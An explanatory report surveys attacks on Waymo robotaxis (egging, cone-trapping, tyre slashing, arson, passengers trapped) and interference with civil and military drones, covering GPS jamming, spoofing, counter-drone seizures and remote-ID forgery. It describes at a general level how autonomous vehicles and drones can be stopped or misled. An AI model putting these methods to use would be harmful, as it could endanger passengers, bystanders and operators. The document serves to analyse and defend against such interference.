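Waymo began offering driverless rides in Denver in September 2026. Soon afterwards, a man started trapping its cars in and around the city centre and throwing eggs at them. According to a press account of the police report, quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he would stop his car in front of a Waymo and place traffic cones around the Waymo so that it could not move. He threw the eggs either from his seat or after getting out, then drove away.

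Waymo counts at least 30 of these attacks. One of its investigators reported seven to the police, all believed to be by the same man. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports seven in October alone, so the police report may cover only that month.

The cost of the egging is small but uncertain. Tangermann reports a total of about $2,000, while Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* says the company paid up to $2,000 to clean the cars. If $2,000 covered all 30 attacks, cleaning cost about $67 per attack. Waymo also had to take the cars out of service and presumably lost fares.

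Police have photographs and video of the man and traced the Corolla to a company that leases cars to ride-hailing drivers. He may therefore be a Lyft driver who resents the competition, but nobody has confirmed his occupation or motive.

The district attorney's office declined to bring charges and regarded the case as a civil matter. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," said its spokesman, Matt Jablow. The office continued to collect evidence of possible damage, and Jablow said it would also work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way of stopping the man. When Stumpf wrote on 3 December, officials were still considering whether the eggings were a crime, and nobody had publicly named him.

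The cones kept the cars from moving, although the eggs attracted the headlines. The sensors detected the cones correctly, and treating cones as a road closure is reasonable because road workers use them for that purpose. But a robotaxi cannot determine whether the person who placed them was authorised to do so. A fake "road closed" sign would exploit the same weakness.

Arizona had a similar case before Denver's persistent egg thrower. In 2020, a man followed Waymo's vans in his car all day so that he could hit several of them with eggs, according to The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (2021).

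### Slashed tyres, broken windows and fire

The most concentrated series of attacks on record was the slashing of Waymo cars' tyres between 24 and 26 June 2024. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office charged one person with 17 counts of vandalism, each for damage it valued at more than $400. The defendant pleaded not guilty. Waymo told KQED that passengers were in some of the cars.

Crowds have done much more damage to individual cars. On the evening of 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, people surrounded a Waymo, broke its windows and set off fireworks inside, and the car burned. Fortune (2024) reports that about ten people were involved and that onlookers cheered as someone hit the windows with a skateboard. The car was empty and nobody was hurt, according to Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco*. In Los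 Angeles, a crowd at an illegal street gathering smashed another empty Waymo, pulled off a door and took its badges, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo vehicle vandalized during street takeover near Beverly Center*.

In June 2025, people set fire to several Waymos in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. 404 Media (2025) could not establish how many burned. Police warned people to keep away because burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases. No riders or Waymo employees were hurt, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo withdrew from downtown Los Angeles and diverted its cars from parts of San Francisco, where there were similar protests. These restrictions reduced its service far more than the loss of the burnt cars did.

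Attacks by individuals continued in 2026. Los Angeles police arrested a man after a bystander filmed him attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood on the afternoon of 11 July, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

### Why a cautious car is easy to hold

A person who steps in front of a car is betting that it will stop. In 2018 the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball analysed encounters between pedestrians and self-driving cars as a version of the game of chicken, in which each side does better if the other gives way. The invented figures below show each side's gain or loss.

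| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Person steps out | Person +1, car −1 | Person −10,000, car −10,000 |
| Person waits | Person 0, car −1 | Person 0, car 0 |

The person's gain of 1 might be a quicker crossing, a funny video or a delayed robotaxi. Once the person is in the road, the car does best by yielding, because it loses 1 instead of 10,000. Someone who knows this does best by stepping out.

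Human drivers also prefer not to hit people, but pedestrians cannot count on them to notice and stop. If *p* is the chance that the car fails to stop, the person's expected gain from stepping out is:

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 10,000

Suppose a human driver fails to stop once in 1,000 times. The expected gain from stepping out is then about −9, so the person waits. If a robotaxi fails to stop only once in a million times, the expected gain is about +0.99, and the person steps out. The expected gain is zero at a failure rate of about one in 10,000. An operator could deter people by making its cars less reliable at stopping, but it could not defend doing so.

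A penalty can change the result without making the car more dangerous. The person will wait if:

chance of identification × penalty > gain from stepping out

In Denver, police may have a fairly high chance of identifying the man, because they have his picture and know which car he used. But he has not been punished so far, so the cameras have not raised the expected penalty for interference.

The game leaves out minor disputes over who goes first, in which a car can drive more assertively without endangering anyone. We Got This Covered's *After these Waymo controversies, we'll stick with Uber* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Waymo's cars had begun to drive more like assertive human cab drivers. Driving this way may discourage people who only want to push in, but it does not help when somebody stands against the bumper.

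### Passengers in a car that will not leave

On 9 May 2026, Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat of a Waymo at a traffic light in San Francisco when two men approached. One held the bumper and the car stayed still, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*. The men then smashed its windows and climbed on it. Watson asked Waymo's remote staff to move the car, but they declined. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he was trapped for about ten minutes and could not sound the horn. Watson said he had feared for his life. He reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy.

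Another San Francisco passenger, Fulop, described a similar attack in the New York Times report. A man who seemed furious at the car itself hammered on its windows, tried to open the locked doors and said he wanted to kill the people inside. Fulop and his companions called the emergency services and Waymo's support line. Waymo said it would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing near it. According to Hoodline (2026), the software does not let a passenger climb into the driver's seat and take over.

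Passengers in this position can call for help and wait behind locked doors, or get out. With the attacker at the door, Fulop reasonably thought getting out would be more dangerous. Waymo's support agents will stay on the line and can work with the police, but they cannot redirect the car, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News (2024). In the same report, a passenger describes a man who tried to get into his car at a red light and briefly showed what looked like a knife. The incident ended before the passenger could call anyone, and he wished somebody could have "slammed on the gas".

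A human taxi driver might have done so, and there is a strong case for giving robotaxi passengers the same chance of escape. But a remote worker would have to decide within seconds, from camera images, whether the car could leave without running somebody over. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Gazetteer SF that an ordinary support worker would probably not understand the situation quickly enough to help the passenger. He suggested that a trained crisis team with full control of the car might work better, but said the industry was not ready to settle who would be responsible if the team made a mistake. Hackers who broke into a remote driving system could also do more harm than they could through today's remote assistance, which only gives the car advice.

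Smaller improvements would avoid some of these problems. A horn button for passengers could bring witnesses, although it would not move the car. Software that recognised an attack could alert the police without waiting for a frightened passenger to explain it. Researchers have begun to work on such recognition. *REVIVE* (2026), for instance, presents a framework for detecting vandalism of self-driving cars and recovering from it.

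### How often it happens

There appears to be no official count of attacks on robotaxis. The best-known old figure is at least 21 attacks in Arizona from 2017, when most of the cars still had safety drivers. It comes from a New York Times report, which 9to5Google's *Unhappy Arizona residents slashing Waymo tires, derailing self-driving cars, more* summarised. One attacker threatened a safety driver with a handgun.

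Based on prosecutors' statements and news reports, the best-known Waymo cases since 2024 add up to about 65 incidents. These include the 30 attacks in Denver, the 17 alleged tyre slashings in San Francisco and four incidents attributed to the man accused of putting a cone over a LiDAR. The other 15 or so were individual attacks, threats, fires and pranks, counting the Los Angeles fires as five cars. Stumpf puts Waymo's driverless distance at more than 270 million miles, nearly all of it since the start of 2024.

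| Assumption | Incidents | Miles per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Well-publicised cases only | 65 | 4.2 million |
| The same, without the Denver man | 35 | 7.7 million |
| For each of the 35 other cases, about three more went unreported | 180 | 1.5 million |

The last line applies Denver's ratio of 30 known attacks to seven reported ones to the rest of the country. It is only an illustration, because many of the other cases were far more serious than an egging and so more likely to reach the police. Waymo's cars now drive about 4 million miles a week, so at the rate in the first line they would have roughly one well-publicised incident a week.

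Miles are also a poor measure of exposure. A car waiting outside a bar at midnight covers no distance but may be at greater risk than one on a quiet suburban road. The national figure also doesn't show how serious the problem is in a particular city. One man in Denver accounts for nearly half of the 65 incidents, which raises the national figure but not the rates in other cities. The figure would also be higher if it counted affected cars instead of incidents, since the mass booking counts as one incident but tied up about 50 cars.

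Under-reporting certainly lowers the count, though nobody knows by how much. Pilots have an official system for reporting laser strikes, but the main US reports on self-driving cars concern crashes. According to the IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute, California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions that cause any damage, while the federal rule covers crashes that cause injury or property damage. A window broken without a collision does not clearly fall under either rule. Crash reports can also be incomplete. The Frisc found that Waymo's reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles omitted a six-car collision in January 2025 that involved one of its cars and killed a man and his dog.

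Since late 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, has required operators to report more, including "stoppage events" and details of individual incidents that are not collisions (CPUC, 2024). An earlier CPUC document describes stoppages as vehicles "not moving when they should be". A car boxed in by a prankster's cones might fit that description, but a car that stops for a person in front of it arguably does not, since it should not be moving.

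The public may not see these reports in full. In a filing after a hearing in January 2026, Waymo voluntarily released some data on stoppages but maintained that the data in its quarterly reports was confidential. Operators have a legitimate reason not to disclose which methods of attack work, because publicity can produce imitators, as it did with Kia thefts. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from calculating a reliable rate of attacks, and a company expanding into new cities has a commercial reason to keep the number of known attacks low.

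California legislators tried to close part of this gap with *CA AB3061*, which would have required companies, from July 2025, to report any assault or harassment of a passenger or safety driver. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

Publicity can also make interference appear to be rising faster than it is. A burning car makes the national news, whereas a cone on a bonnet usually gets that coverage only if reporters are already interested in the subject. The Denver man had been active for about two months before his case became widely known. A rise in news reports during 2026 could reflect more attacks, more reporters looking for a robotaxi story or more cars, and the fleet has certainly grown.

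### No confirmed case of deceived sensors

There appears to be no public record of a confirmed case in which a hostile person deceived a robotaxi's sensors. None of the well-publicised attacks involved a spoofed satellite signal, a false LiDAR object or a patch designed to defeat a detector. In the nearest cases, people covered sensors, but a cone over a LiDAR blocks its view without deceiving it.

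This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a car that brakes for a phantom obstacle may just appear to have a fault. Waymo could look for spoofing in its sensor logs, but outsiders cannot check whether it has done so or what it found. Sensor deception has probably not become a common street crime, but the information made public so far does not rule out a few unsuccessful or unnoticed attempts.

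The rarity is easy to understand even so, since a hand on the bumper stops a robotaxi as completely as a laser could.

### What opponents object to

Public distrust of self-driving cars is widespread. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2022, 44 per cent of US adults thought widespread use of driverless cars would be bad for society, and 26 per cent thought it would be good. In early 2025 the motoring organisation AAA found that 13 per cent of US drivers would trust a self-driving car to carry them, while about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. These surveys measure trust in the technology, and people who would refuse to ride in a robotaxi may still strongly disapprove of setting fire to one.

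Critics' most practical complaint is that robotaxis block roads. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reports that San Francisco's transport agency recorded repeated unplanned stops in 2023 that blocked traffic, buses and trams. It also describes about ten robotaxis that stopped at the same time in the city's North Beach district and could not clear the road. In Austin, city leaders said Waymos had obstructed emergency operations, including the response to a mass shooting in March 2026, according to a CNN investigation cited by SFist (2026). San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote in a letter that robotaxis stuck in the city's traffic had blocked important streets on 4 July 2026. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events in the city.

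Residents also resent smaller violations. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that the company received 589 tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July. That is about 80 a week in 2025 and more than 140 a week in 2026, partly because Waymo had more cars on the road. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes residents who complained that driverless cars ran red lights, parked in bus stops and failed to yield to pedestrians. These comments show what opponents object to, but people who write in tend to have stronger views than their neighbours.

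Some opponents fear for their livelihoods. The Denver man's leased car suggests that this may well have been his motive, and whether or not it was, drivers who compete with robotaxis for fares do have this fear. Others see the cars as part of police surveillance. TIME lists this among the explanations offered for the Los Angeles fires, along with a Wall Street Journal report that protesters partly wanted to block traffic. Los Angeles police had obtained video from a Waymo while investigating a hit-and-run. Waymo told LAist that it thought its cars had just happened to be at the protests. Some people in the crowd may have targeted the cars deliberately, while others attacked them because they were there.

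Opponents can also object through official channels, but some regard those as weak. CNN reported that some lawmakers were frustrated by the limited oversight of robotaxi companies. In Arizona, a bill that would have required companies to report near-misses failed to advance. Branches of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) filed a formal complaint against Waymo with California's regulator in March 2026. SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026) includes plans on unaccompanied minors that Lyft and an Uber subsidiary drew up in 2016, which suggests that the dispute is partly about children riding alone. Frustration with regulators helps explain why people put cones on empty cars, but it does not excuse trapping passengers.

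### Charges, lawsuits and gaps in the law

Vandalism law works best when the offender damages something. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office charged the man accused of the six-week spree in the city with three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 in damage and one count of lesser damage by someone with earlier vandalism convictions (*Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles*, 2025). In the final incident, on 11 August, a passenger was inside the car, and surveillance video showed the attacker stamping on its windscreen.

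The public defender in the tyre-slashing case said the client needed help, not jail, and accused prosecutors of punishing poor people on behalf of corporations. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins replied that people who vandalise property must be held accountable. A larger fine will probably do very little to deter an offender who is ill or desperate.

It is less clear which offence covers obstruction without damage. Colorado prohibits obstructing a street without legal privilege, and its offence of second-degree criminal tampering covers tampering with somebody's property to cause inconvenience or annoyance. Both could plausibly apply to the Denver man, although cones placed around a car may not count as tampering with it. In its reported comments, the district attorney's office discussed damage but did not say whether it had considered either offence. California prohibits tampering with a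 vehicle without the owner's consent, which seems a closer fit for a cone on the bonnet or over a sensor.

These offences would cover the delay to one car, but the greater harm may be to a trapped passenger or an ambulance stuck behind it. San Francisco police classified the attack on Watson's car only as "malicious mischief", which fits the damage to the windows better than the effect on Watson.

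The operator can also sue, as Waymo did in 2024 when it brought civil claims against two people it accused of damaging its cars. A lawsuit does not require the police to believe that a crime took place, and a court can order an offender to stay away from the vehicles. But suing is a poor remedy for something as small as a $67 egging, and most vandals could not pay for a destroyed robotaxi. The operator also needs to know whom to sue. In Denver, the leasing company presumably has a record of who rented the Corolla. Police may struggle to demand that record while prosecutors doubt there was a crime, but a civil court could order the leasing company to produce it.

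### Onboard video and its limits

In the tyre-slashing case, Waymo's cameras captured all 17 incidents. Few vandals of ordinary parked cars leave behind so much evidence.

Even with a clear recording, police still have to identify the person in it. In January 2026 a burglar took a Waymo to and from a yoga studio in San Francisco. Hughes (2026), in *Burglary Suspect Makes A Clean Getaway In A Waymo*, notes that the car had 29 cameras, and somebody had to book the ride through an account. TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026) reported that police still had no suspect about six months later.

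Waymo also controls the recordings, so victims may be unable to get them. It refused to give Watson the video of the attack on his car, saying he had no proper legal justification. According to Barmann, the police could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. Slashdot's *Some Passengers Riding in Waymo's Driverless Cars Face Uncomfortable Situations* describes an earlier case in which people in another vehicle harassed a passenger. She asked for the footage because she had not caught their number plate, and Waymo declined.

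Video from robotaxis also shows bystanders and other passengers, so there are good reasons not to release it freely. In July 2026 Waymo alerted police in San Mateo, California, to two 15-year-old passengers who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from a car. Police boasted on social media that Waymo knew where people's teenagers were. Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) treats the case as part of a wider dispute about surveillance by robotaxis. Using the cameras more against vandals would make attackers easier to identify, but it would also strengthen one of the reasons some protesters give for attacking the cars.

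## Recorded interference with drones in service

A person on the street can stop a robotaxi by hand, but interfering with a drone in flight requires a weapon or a radio transmitter. Few confirmed cases involve civil drones, and wind or natural disturbances of satellite signals can cause failures that look much like attacks. Nearly all the evidence about large-scale jamming comes from war.

### Drone shows that lost their position

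In a drone light show, hundreds of small drones fly a choreographed pattern close together, each using satellite navigation to hold its place. Gong explains in *Why Ehang's record-breaking 1,374-drone show became a disaster?* that when a drone loses the signal, its safety routine typically has it hover, drifting with the wind. If the signal doesn't return, the drone descends, landing in the water if the show is over a harbour.

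On 27 October 2018, 46 of 100 drones fell during a show over Victoria Harbour in Hong Kong. The shows on the two previous evenings had gone normally. South China Morning Post's *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming* puts the damage at HK$1 million or more, about HK$22,000 for each lost drone. Anthony Lau, head of the city's tourism board, said police had ruled out hacking and concluded that someone had jammed the GPS signal, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Dozens of Drones Crash after GPS Jammed Causing HK$1M in Damages*.

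*Hong Kong Drone Light Show Goes Wrong* (Smith, 2018) reports that some experts doubted the drones had been deliberately jammed, because only some of them had failed. Others suspected weak reception in parts of the harbour or interference from the thousands of phones in the crowd. The partial failure is not very strong evidence against jamming, since a jammer's signal weakens with distance and obstacles can block it, so it could easily affect only half a fleet. Permanently weak reception is also hard to reconcile with the show's two successful evenings.

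A temporary natural disturbance is harder to exclude. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ10*, a written reply to a legislator, attributes the cancellation of two shows in the city in 2024 to solar activity, which disturbed the upper atmosphere and prevented the drones from receiving good satellite signals. But the sun was near the peak of its activity cycle in 2024 and near the minimum in 2018, so this explanation is less likely for the earlier show. Jamming remains the most plausible cause, although the case for it rests on the conclusions of the police and organisers, not on published signal recordings.

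Nobody appears to have been arrested for the jamming. The South China Morning Post editorial *Lessons to be learned from Hong Kong drones fiasco* had warned that the culprit might be impossible to find, because the person could have been a few hundred metres or more than a kilometre away.

| Show | Drones affected | Cause given | Culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an, May 2018 | 496 of 1,374 | Targeted GPS jamming, according to the operator | Never identified |
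| Hong Kong, October 2018 | 46 of 100 | GPS jamming, according to police and organisers | Never publicly identified |
| Melbourne, July 2023 | 427 of 500 | Strong wind, according to official investigators | None |
| Sydney, May 2026 | 89 of about 1,000 | Change in radio conditions, according to the operator | None, according to the operator |

The Xi'an claim is weaker than the Hong Kong one because it came from EHang, the company whose drones had failed. Some spectators wanted refunds and critics blamed EHang's control system, so the company had a reason to blame an outside cause. As independent support, Gong mentions a drone owner who wrote online that his aircraft had also briefly lost control.

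The worst loss of the four, at the Melbourne show, involved no attacker. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated it and published its findings in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* (2025). According to DroneXL (2025), the wind at times reached double the drones' limit of 8 metres per second, and some drones drifted out of formation and collided. A spectator without the flight data could easily have mistaken this for jamming.

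In Sydney, safety features brought down some of the drones. The operator, SkyMagic, which had also run the Hong Kong show, said that unreliable position data had triggered automatic landings. According to SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*, drones that reached the geofence, a virtual boundary around the display, shut down and fell into the water so that they could not fly towards people. Anyone able to disrupt the position data could therefore have destroyed drones without taking control of them.

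According to DroneXL (2026), SkyMagic said the interference was not deliberate but did not identify the source. The ATSB expected to finish its own investigation in the last quarter of 2026.

### Shots from the ground

In June 2024 a 72-year-old man in Lake County, Florida, fired a handgun at a drone that was making practice deliveries for Walmart. He told police he thought it was watching him. Fortune (2024) describes the damage as a bullet hole in the cargo, although headlines said he had shot the drone down. He admitted firing and reached a plea agreement, according to Latin Times' *Elderly Florida Man Fires Gun at Walmart Delivery Drone*. WTSP's *Florida man who shot down Walmart drone ordered to pay $5,000* adds that children were playing nearby, so the shot endangered people as well as the drone.

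Two years later, a man in another part of Florida allegedly fired a BB gun at a sheriff's drone that was helping to look for a bear. The drone filmed him, according to Viviani's *Caught on camera* (2026). Police arrested him, and he faces a charge of shooting at an aircraft (The Independent, *Florida man uses BB gun to shoot at police drone*, 2026).

Police identified a suspect in both shootings, whereas nobody publicly identified a jammer in Xi'an or Hong Kong. Two cases are far too few to calculate a rate, and shootings with no suspect may never reach the news. Still, one would expect shooters to be easier to identify, because a gun is loud and has a short range, and the drone may be carrying a camera. A jammer is silent, works from further away and leaves no mark on the aircraft.

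### Taking over a civil drone

There appears to be no well-documented case of a criminal taking over a delivery drone in flight. Researchers, however, have misled civil drones about their position. In 2012 a team from the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to make a small helicopter drone descend towards the ground, until a safety pilot intervened. *Trojan spoofing* (Westbrook, 2023) reports that in 2015 researchers at the Chinese company Qihoo changed the position that a DJI drone calculated. The same method can make a drone enter a forbidden zone by giving its software a false position.

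When a drone stops responding to its pilot, a fault often explains it as well as interference does. In March 2026, after eight flights without trouble that day, a Norwegian Coast Guard drone accelerated, did not respond to its pilot's commands and hit a building in the port of Harstad. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority opened its *Investigation of an incident with a drone operated from a coastguard vessel* to find out why the pilot lost control, and nobody has established that someone else took over the drone.

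Police now take over drones lawfully. States that hosted matches at the 2026 football World Cup bought devices that take over drones by radio, as well as nets, according to FLYING Magazine. One product, Sentrycs, reads a drone's control link and lands the drone at a chosen spot. The FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter no-drone zones around the venues and seized more than 700, according to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*.

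Police may have seized some of those 700 drones after they landed, rather than by taking control of them in flight, because teams on the ground also looked for pilots and could confiscate their drones. During the tournament, officials said they had stopped more than 300 drones without force but did not disclose how, DroneDJ reports. Most of the pilots were probably hobbyists who wanted pictures.

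### Intercepted video and a captured drone

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used software costing about 26 dollars to record live video from American Predator drones. The video link was unencrypted, so anyone with a suitable receiver could watch. US forces found recordings on a captured militant's laptop in 2008 and on more laptops in 2009. The militants did not control the drones, but they could learn which places the Americans were watching.

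US officials had known about the weakness since the Bosnian war in the 1990s but assumed that local opponents would not know how to exploit it. Fixing it was slow because it meant changing both the aircraft and the receivers that troops carried. In 2012 WIRED reported that only 30 to 50 per cent of Predator and larger Reaper drones were fully encrypted.

In 2011, Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, a secret American surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's control link, which put it on autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran as though it had reached its base in Afghanistan. American officials said it had malfunctioned.

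The condition of the drone gives the Iranian account some support, since an aircraft that breaks down at high altitude usually suffers more damage. But a stable aircraft can also glide down without a pilot, and Iran covered the underside of the drone when it displayed it. The Texas experiment gives the account only limited support because it used civil GPS. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to forge, and a drone like this would normally carry inertial sensors as a cross-check. Iran certainly had the drone, but it has not published data that would prove how it got it.

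Even a false claim of successful interference has propaganda value. In June 2026 an Iran-linked group claimed to have broken into the FBI's counter-drone video at the World Cup. A cybersecurity company traced the supposed evidence to marketing footage from 2024, according to *Playbook or Rental?*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

In January 2018 thirteen armed drones attacked Russian forces in Syria, mainly at the Khmeimim air base, and Westbrook reports that the defenders jammed, captured or shot down all of them. The Russian defence ministry said that its electronic warfare units had taken control of six, of which three landed more or less intact and three exploded when they hit the ground. The drones followed preprogrammed routes and so probably had no pilot's link to seize, but the Russians may have disturbed their satellite navigation. The figures come from the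 defending side, but the outcome is easier to believe than Iran's story because the attack did largely fail.

### How many drones jamming stops in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 produced far more evidence. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London, drew on interviews and data from the Ukrainian military and found that Ukraine lost about 90 per cent of the drones it used between February and July 2022. Small four-rotor drones survived about three flights on average, and only about a third of all missions succeeded. In May 2023 RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing roughly 10,000 drones a month.

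Russian jamming was a major cause, but these totals also include drones that crashed, broke down or were shot at. Later figures also combine jamming with other causes. In February 2025 RUSI reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the pilot. These drones are meant to be destroyed on impact, so the figure measures failed missions rather than lost aircraft. Jakub Jajcay, a volunteer who had served in a Ukrainian drone unit, wrote that 43 per cent of its flights hit the intended target, which is consistent with the better end of RUSI's range.

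Ukraine also jams and spoofs the long-range drones that Russia sends against its cities. On the night of 25 November 2024, Russia launched 188 drones. Ukraine's air force said it had shot down 76 and lost track of about 95, probably because of electronic warfare, while five had flown towards Belarus. If jamming had diverted all 95, it would have stopped more drones than guns and missiles did. But some were cheap decoys, which may have run out of fuel, and a drone that disappears from radar has not necessarily failed.

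In 2025 the air force began to combine drones shot down and drones suppressed electronically into one figure, so later totals give less information about jamming. CSIS mentions a recent attack in which Ukrainian defences brought down more than three-quarters of the drones, and attributes this mainly to the skill of the defences' operators.

Both armies have reasons to distort their figures. A defender may exaggerate what its jammers achieve, while a unit that needs more drones may blame jamming for its pilots' mistakes. Nobody has published a reliable count of drones lost to jamming alone. The best-supported conclusion is that small radio-controlled drones usually failed over much of the front, partly because of jamming.

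### Adaptations and what they cost

A jammer succeeds if its signal is strong enough at the drone compared with the pilot's. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so:

jammer's advantage = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

If a pilot 5 kilometres from a drone and a jammer 500 metres from it transmit at the same power, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger at the drone. Navigation satellite signals are even weaker than the pilot's, because they come from about 20,000 kilometres away.

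Pilots first responded by changing frequency. Some switched to channels that the enemy did not jam, and others used radios that jump between channels many times a second. A jammer that has to cover ten channels can put only a tenth of its power into each. In the same example, it would match the pilot's signal from 1.6 kilometres away, compared with 5 kilometres if it covered only one channel. The protection lasts only until the other side notices the change. Each new channel needs different radios and antennas, and units may jam their own side's drones if they do not coordinate.

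Russia protected its long-range drones with better antennas. An array of small antennas can combine the signals it receives so that signals from a jammer's direction cancel out. In principle, an array of *n* antennas can cancel jammers in up to *n* − 1 directions. Investigators who examined wreckage in Ukraine found arrays of four antennas, then eight, then sixteen, so the defenders needed more jammers in more places. The larger arrays make each drone more expensive.

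Fibre-optic control replaces the radio link with a thin glass fibre that the drone unwinds as it flies. The fibre carries commands to the drone and video back to the operator. Jammers cannot disrupt this link, and radio sensors cannot detect the drone's approach. Russian units used such drones on a large scale in 2024, particularly in the fighting for Russia's Kursk region, and Ukraine followed. In 2025 both sides reported flights of 20 kilometres or more.

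But the drone has to carry its fibre on a spool, and a spool for 10 kilometres can weigh more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. The drone is also slower and turns less sharply, and the fibre can snap or catch in trees. Soldiers have responded with methods that can stop a drone however it is controlled, including shotguns and long tunnels of netting over roads.

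Other drones need the pilot less. In the simplest form of onboard visual guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the drone's software follows it for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often strongest. More capable systems work out the drone's position without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for one hit falls from about 6.7 to 1.3. The estimate draws on Ukrainian developers and military users, many of whom want more investment in the technology, so it may be too high for ordinary conditions.

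Visual guidance requires an extra processor and often a better camera on each drone. It works poorly in fog or over featureless snow, and old images may no longer match a town that shelling has destroyed. The software can also lock on to a decoy or a civilian vehicle. Jamming cannot stop the drone at that point, and the pilot cannot stop it either if the link has failed.

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones launched from lorries and reportedly controlled through Russia's own mobile phone network. During that year Russian authorities repeatedly tried to hinder drone attacks by switching off mobile internet across whole regions, which also left residents without it.

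### What carries over to civil drones

Visual navigation is the wartime adaptation with the most obvious civil use. A drone that can navigate by camera does not have to land or drift when it loses satellite signals. A delivery company flies over the same neighbourhoods every day, so it can keep its images of them current, which an army often cannot do. Encrypted links are as useful to a delivery company as to an army, and they are cheap to include in a new design.

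Fibre-optic control makes little sense for deliveries because the fibres would fall across streets and gardens. Changing frequencies is also of limited use because civil operators, unlike soldiers, must keep to the frequencies that their licence or the general rules permit, and anyone who wants to jam their drones can look those up.

The attackers also differ. An army can mount a powerful jammer on a vehicle, run it for weeks and accept the disruption to everyone nearby. A civil offender probably has a small device, which may be cheap. In 2018 the South China Morning Post found nearly 250 products for jamming or hacking drones on one Chinese shopping site, priced from 100 to 50,000 yuan. A jammer reveals its position whenever it transmits, so somebody at the front may fire at it within minutes, but in a city it may run for months before anyone looks for it, as the jammers near Newark airport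 did.

Military and civil drone operators differ most in the losses they can accept. Ukraine could keep using attack drones even when most of them failed, because each cost little compared with its target. At Zipline's 2026 volume of more than a million deliveries, interference that brought down one flight in 10,000 would have dropped about 100 drones on or near people's homes. Regulators would presumably stop the service long before that. Someone attacking civil drones can therefore cause serious disruption with a success rate too low to be useful in war.

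These differences also limit how a defender can respond to a hostile drone. CSIS notes that battlefield sensors worked at World Cup stadiums largely unchanged, but battlefield weapons did not, because debris could fall on the crowd and jamming could disrupt the radios of police and medical teams. Officials had about 90 seconds after detecting a drone to decide what to do. The only physical interceptor publicly known to have been chosen for the tournament fires a tethered net and tows the drone away.

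Police in Kansas City received signal-jamming "drone guns" and sensors, paid for with part of $14 million in federal funds, according to Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026). Within the first days of the World Cup, the FBI had detected 22 drones in the city's no-fly zones and seized 16.

### Identification broadcasts and their limits

US remote identification rules require most drones to broadcast their own position and that of their control station. The European Union introduced a similar requirement for many drones in January 2024, and Britain began phasing in its own in January 2026. A police officer with a phone or a simple receiver can use the broadcast to find the pilot.

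An outsider can falsify these messages. The US rules do not require a drone to sign its broadcast cryptographically, so a receiver cannot verify the sender from the message alone. Researchers have used small transmitters to make several nonexistent drones appear at once on a receiver's map. A fake drone near a runway could cause an airport to close, and a false location for the operator could send police to the wrong house.

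Police can compare the broadcast with other evidence. If a message places a drone 200 metres to the north but the radio signal arrives from the south, or radar detects nothing there, the message is probably false. A digital signature would make forgery harder, provided that pilots could not easily copy each other's keys. It would not help police detect a pilot who switches the broadcast off. It also would not guarantee that the position is correct, because a drone with a spoofed satellite receiver would sign and broadcast the wrong location.

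Identification also removes the anonymity of law-abiding drone pilots but not of attackers, since somebody with a jammer or a gun broadcasts no identification. An attacker may even use a delivery company's broadcasts to learn when the next drone is coming.

### Who may lawfully disable a drone

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The authorities in Lake County used state charges instead, and the man paid 5,000 dollars. People generally have no right to shoot a drone, even if they believe it is spying on their garden.

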